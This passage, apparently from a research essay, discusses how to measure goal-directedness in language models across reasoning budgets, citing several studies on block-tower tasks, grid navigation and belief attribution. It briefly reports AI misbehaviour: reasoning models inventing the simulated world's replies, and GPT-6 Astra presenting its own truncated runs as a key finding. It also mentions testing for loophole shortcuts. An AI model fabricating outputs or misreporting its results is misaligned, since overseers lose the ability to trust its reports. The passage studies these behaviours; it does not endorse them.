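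The main comparison should be between assigned budgets, not between attempts that happened to be short or long, since Hägele and colleagues found that the two comparisons can point in opposite directions. Recording the actual reasoning length is still necessary, because it shows whether the assigned budget had any effect. It also gives a rough estimate of the effect of extra tokens:

$$\text{effect per token} = \frac{\text{change in choices between budgets}}{\text{change in average reasoning length}}.$$

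If a larger budget adds 400 tokens of reasoning on average and lowers the share of highest bids by 20 percentage points, each extra 100 tokens lowers that share by about 5 points. This estimate assumes that the budget affects choices only through the length of the reasoning, which would be false if the model had been told about the limit.

Repeating each attempt, perhaps 20 times, would separate consistent mistakes from scattered ones. With 50 problems, four versions of each, and five budgets, this would take 20,000 short attempts, which is practical for a small model. To test for shortcuts, the matched versions would be the same problem with and without the suspected loophole.

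| Pattern | Explanation it favours | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices become more profitable as the budget grows | The limit was hiding the goal | Longer reasoning leads the model to adopt a new goal or role |
| The model favours whichever bid is likeliest to win, and finds it more reliably with more tokens | The model wants to win | It misunderstands the task in the same way each time |
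| The model picks the highest bid under every rule on small budgets, but not on large ones | A cached response that reasoning overrides | The forced answer doesn't match the reasoning |
| Choices scatter on small budgets and settle on the profitable bid on large ones | Noisy estimates | The model guesses when it hasn't finished |
| High reward after little reasoning, only when the loophole is present | A shortcut | The loophole also makes the honest task easier |
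| High reward after little reasoning, with or without the loophole | Skill | Both versions contain another loophole |
| Neither choices nor reasoning length change | None, because the budget had no effect | The model ignores the limit or stops well before it |

If a model reasons for longer but keeps making the same unprofitable choice under every rule, giving it more tokens won't reveal the reason. It might lack the skill to use them, which can happen when a model is trained under a tight token cap, or it might have a cached response that reasoning doesn't correct. Showing it how to calculate the profit from each bid would help distinguish these explanations. If its choices then improved, it had probably lacked the skill.

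## Measuring goal-directedness when ability and effort differ

*Goal-directedness* is how far an agent's behaviour is organised around a goal. A model that can't work out which bid earns the most may be trying just as hard as one that can, and in that case a good measure of goal-directedness should give the two similar scores. Error-incoherence can't do this, because it only separates an agent's scattered mistakes from its consistent ones. Other measures compare behaviour with a particular goal, and their results depend heavily on how they treat ability and budget.

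### How much better than chance a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it is reasonable to attribute a goal to something when doing so helps to predict what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their main example, a mouse has cheese to its left or its right. An observer supposes that the mouse wants the cheese, and uses the Boltzmann model to predict which way it will go. The observer picks the β that predicts the mouse's moves best, then compares those predictions with a guess that treats all *n* available actions as equally likely:

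$$\text{score} = \max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \Pr{}_{\beta}(a \mid s, R) - \ln \tfrac{1}{n}\right].$$

The score is in nats, a unit of information like the bit but based on natural logarithms. If there are two actions, the same amount is always at stake, and the agent picks the right action with probability *p*, the formula becomes

$$\ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| How often the agent picks the right action | Score in nats |
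|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

Suppose an agent picks the right action 90% of the time with a large budget and 60% of the time with a small one. Its goal hasn't changed, but its goal-directedness score falls from 0.37 to 0.02, so it looks almost undirected. Ten choices at 90% provide as much evidence of the goal as about 180 choices at 60%.

A short budget that causes consistent mistakes can be even more misleading. Suppose the hurried chess player can either capture a pawn or leave it. Capturing is right in half the positions and a trap in the other half, but she always captures. She is right half the time, so her score for wanting to win is zero. Her score for wanting pawns is 0.69, the highest possible. When the observer doesn't know the goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score among the candidate goals. Here that would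 be the score for wanting pawns, even though her real goal is to win.

The score also depends on the task. Its maximum is 0.69 for a choice between two actions and 1.39 for a choice between four. In a small simulated grid, MacDermott and colleagues made the target area larger and found that even a perfect agent scored lower for reaching it. When more ways of behaving succeed, success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The researchers describe the score as a measure of evidence and warn that an agent can be goal-directed even when there is little evidence of it.

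### Comparing performance with ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare what an agent achieves with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities. If *R* is the agent's total reward, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the reward from random play and *R*<sub>able</sub> is the reward from full use of its abilities, then

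$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, and random towers average 15 cm. If a model could average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.2 cm, it achieves 1.2 cm of a possible 1.8 cm gain over random, so it scores 1.2/1.8 = 0.67. A less able model that also averages 16.2 cm, but can do no better, scores 1. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

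The researchers tested models in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. When a model had to measure the blocks, it could take any number of readings, each with a typical error of 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a block's height |
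| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, evaluating them and choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers, despite random disruptions and distracting text | The same, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights in advance | All of the above |

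To estimate how well a model could do at information gathering, Everitt and colleagues first asked it to estimate the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the full task by adding one of these errors to each block's true height, picking the two blocks that now looked tallest, and recording the true height of the resulting tower. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and number of blocks. They simulated the other tasks similarly, using errors from each relevant ability.

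They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 attempts at each task for each number of blocks. Most models fell short of a full score, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall could be due to chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one attempt at the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got a reading of 11.32 cm for one of them, although no block was taller than 10 cm. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but did not, and built a poor pair of towers.

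Goal-directedness scores differ from ordinary performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could build a requested arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the arrangement.

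The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But a general habit of stopping early could produce the same order, and all the tasks used the same simulated blocks. The number of measurements a model takes is an ambiguous sign of persistence, because some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement. A devaluation test might show that this repetition was habit.

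### When subtasks get a fresh budget

A model starts each ability test afresh, with nothing else to do. In the full task, it has to divide its effort between several blocks and then build something. If it puts a similar amount of effort into every task regardless of size, the researchers will overestimate what it could do in the full task.

For example, suppose a model takes eight measurements in any task, and has to pick the taller of two blocks that are 9 cm and 8.5 cm tall. In the ability test it takes all eight measurements of one block. With errors of that size for both blocks, it would pick the taller one 87% of the time. In the full task it takes four measurements of each, and picks the taller one 79% of the time. Random play would be right 50% of the time, so the model scores

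$$\frac{79-50}{87-50} \approx 0.78.$$

The agent worked equally hard in both tasks and divided its measurements sensibly, but it appears to have used only about three quarters of its ability. The gap between the ability it had and the ability it used could be larger with more blocks to measure.

Taking fewer measurements per block can also be a good strategy. In one information-gathering attempt with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each. It built the best possible tower from an average of 2.5 measurements per block. Measuring the two shorter blocks again would probably have been wasted effort. Rationing measurements this way wouldn't lower the model's score, which depends only on the tower, but it does make the drop in measurements weaker evidence of slacking.

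Most models didn't build the best arrangement, though. Taking measurements carried no penalty, so a model whose only goal was the tower should have taken more. Everitt and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short or finish quickly. If so, stopping early could serve another goal or be a cached response. The score can't distinguish either possibility from weak motivation.

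Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models got worse as the conversation grew longer. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they tackled the whole task on their own. Conversation length is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores, with some exceptions for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But each subtask came with its own request, so a model that puts similar effort into each request would also do better this way.

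A fairer comparison would limit the model and the simulation to the same total number of measurements. If the model in the two-block example could take only eight measurements, the simulation should also have eight to divide between the blocks, and the model would score 1. Researchers could also deduct a known amount from the model's reward each time it measures, then check whether it measures more when the deduction is smaller.

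Comparing agents with equal computation may still be unfair, because a fresh start can help in itself. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, reports that separate runs of the same AI research agent often got stuck at very different scores, and that much more computation didn't close the gaps. The paper's method periodically splits the agent into parallel copies that keep its files but start a new conversation, then continues from the most successful copy. Across 13 long tasks, its normalised score was 66% higher than that of a single run with the same total computation, and 44% higher than that of the best of several independent runs. These results show that total computation doesn't fully describe an agent's budget, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the new conversations, because repeatedly selecting the best copy probably explains some of it.

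### Reasoning models and first attempts

Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but left them out of the results because these models often made up the simulated world's replies instead of waiting for them. The models they tested are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the study with newer ones and published the results. It is therefore unclear whether current reasoning models would make fuller use of their abilities.

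Current models still fall short on real work, but that alone doesn't show that they stop too soon. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. The models may have lacked the ability, or they may have settled for first attempts they could have improved. Settling early was a risk in the block tasks, where Everitt and colleagues had to remind the models that the first arrangement they thought of might not be the best.

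A model may rely on its first attempt because it puts in little effort or because it can't tell that the attempt was poor. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could ask the same model to judge and improve its first attempts as a separate task. If it can do this well when asked but didn't do it during the larger task, it failed to use an ability it had.

Encouragement can also change how much of its ability a model uses. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its measured ability predicted.

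### Comparing an agent's moves with its own map

An agent can also fail because it is wrong about its situation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for this by comparing a model's moves with a map decoded from its internal activity. The model, GPT-OSS-20B, received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7×7 grids, 79% on 15×15 grids, and 67% on the most maze-like grids.

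The researchers trained a probe to predict what was in each square from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The resulting map placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but showed the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right if this map were correct. The researchers conclude that many of the model's failures came from a poor picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

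This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. A wrong move will sometimes fit a blurry map by chance, especially on open grids, where two directions are often equally good. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, at 87% against 83%. The decoded map did better when several possible positions were allowed for the model and the goal, but this also gave each move more chances to count as correct. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when every layer was altered at once, which doesn't show that the decoded map guides the model. The evidence is stronger for the Sokoban network, where altering the plan often changed which way the network pushed a box.

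Reasoning changed what the probes could find.

| What the probe predicted | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the grid's squares | 75% | 60% |
| The model's next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |

After reasoning, the probe also predicted the next two, three or four moves better than before, but it was worse at predicting sequences of five or more. Even before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the choice of its next move. The model may not have lost the other information, since it can still read the grid and its own written reasoning. But a map decoded after reasoning is less accurate than one decoded before, so someone who compared the model's moves with the later map could mistake the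 probe's errors for a lack of goal-directedness in the model.

The same model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this behaviour is closer to a cached response than to a second goal, although an observer might conclude that the model wanted keys.

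### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They think a score measures only how well a researcher's formal model fits a system. One reason is that there is no natural limit to how finely someone can describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. Other agents make the problem harder, since a mouse that moves away from the cheese could be bad at smelling it or misleading a rival.

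Rajcic and Søgaard don't think looking inside the agent solves the problem, because different internal processes can pursue the same goal. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This shows that the task was hard to read from those networks' raw weights, but goals or plans may still be readable from a network's activity, and researchers have found plans there. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing agents in realistic simulations, which can reveal features such as persistence without assuming that the agent has an internal goal.

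The best reply is to accept that a goal is part of a model of the agent, and test that model's predictions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, did this for beliefs. They gave language models cases from medicine, social science and Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is the werewolf. For each case, they asked 16 questions, such as how likely a player was to be the werewolf and whether to vote that player out. From some of the answers, they inferred a single number for the language model's degree of belief and used it to predict the other answers.

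For the most capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also remained accurate on types of decision and subject areas that Smolin and Wilder hadn't used to fit their method. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. Attributing beliefs to a model can therefore fail, as it largely did for some of these models, so it doesn't depend only on how the observer chooses to see the model.

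This doesn't fully answer Rajcic and Søgaard, since beliefs aren't goals, and two different goals can predict the same choices in every case a researcher tries. But the same approach could work for goals. Researchers could infer a goal from an agent's choices in some tasks, then use it to predict the agent's choices in others, including tasks where similar goals call for different actions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools, provided researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable.

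Those assumptions should include the amount and content of reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. The choice of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. A model's score may therefore describe only what it does after a certain kind of reasoning.

### What a score has to report about budget

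A researcher can adapt Everitt and colleagues' formula by measuring performance and ability at the same budget *b*:

$$\text{goal-directedness}(b) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(b)] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}(b)] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

The invented agent in the table chooses between two actions and earns 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
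|---|---|---|
| Right choices | 60% | 90% |
| Right choices with full use of its ability at that budget | 62% | 95% |
| Maximum entropy score | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Score relative to ability at the same budget | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Score relative to ability at the large budget | 0.22 | 0.89 |

Depending on the measure, the agent with a small budget looks almost undirected, weakly directed, or nearly as directed as it is with a large budget. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the budgets for both the full task and the ability tests. Scores at several budgets are even more useful, because an agent that looks undirected at only one budget may just be short of time.

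The report should also state how much computation the agent used, since many models leave much of their budget unused. If an agent stops early when more computation would have helped it, the cause may be weak motivation, poor judgement about when to stop, or training that favoured short answers. If it ran out of tokens, its score is weak evidence about its motivation.

Researchers need to count unfinished attempts separately. Everitt and colleagues left out attempts that took too long, usually more than about 100 steps, though this was rare for the larger models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models, and it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If a model leaves 22% of its attempts unfinished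 and is right in 80% of the rest, it is right in only 62% of all attempts. A reader who sees just one of these figures can't tell how much the limit affected the result.
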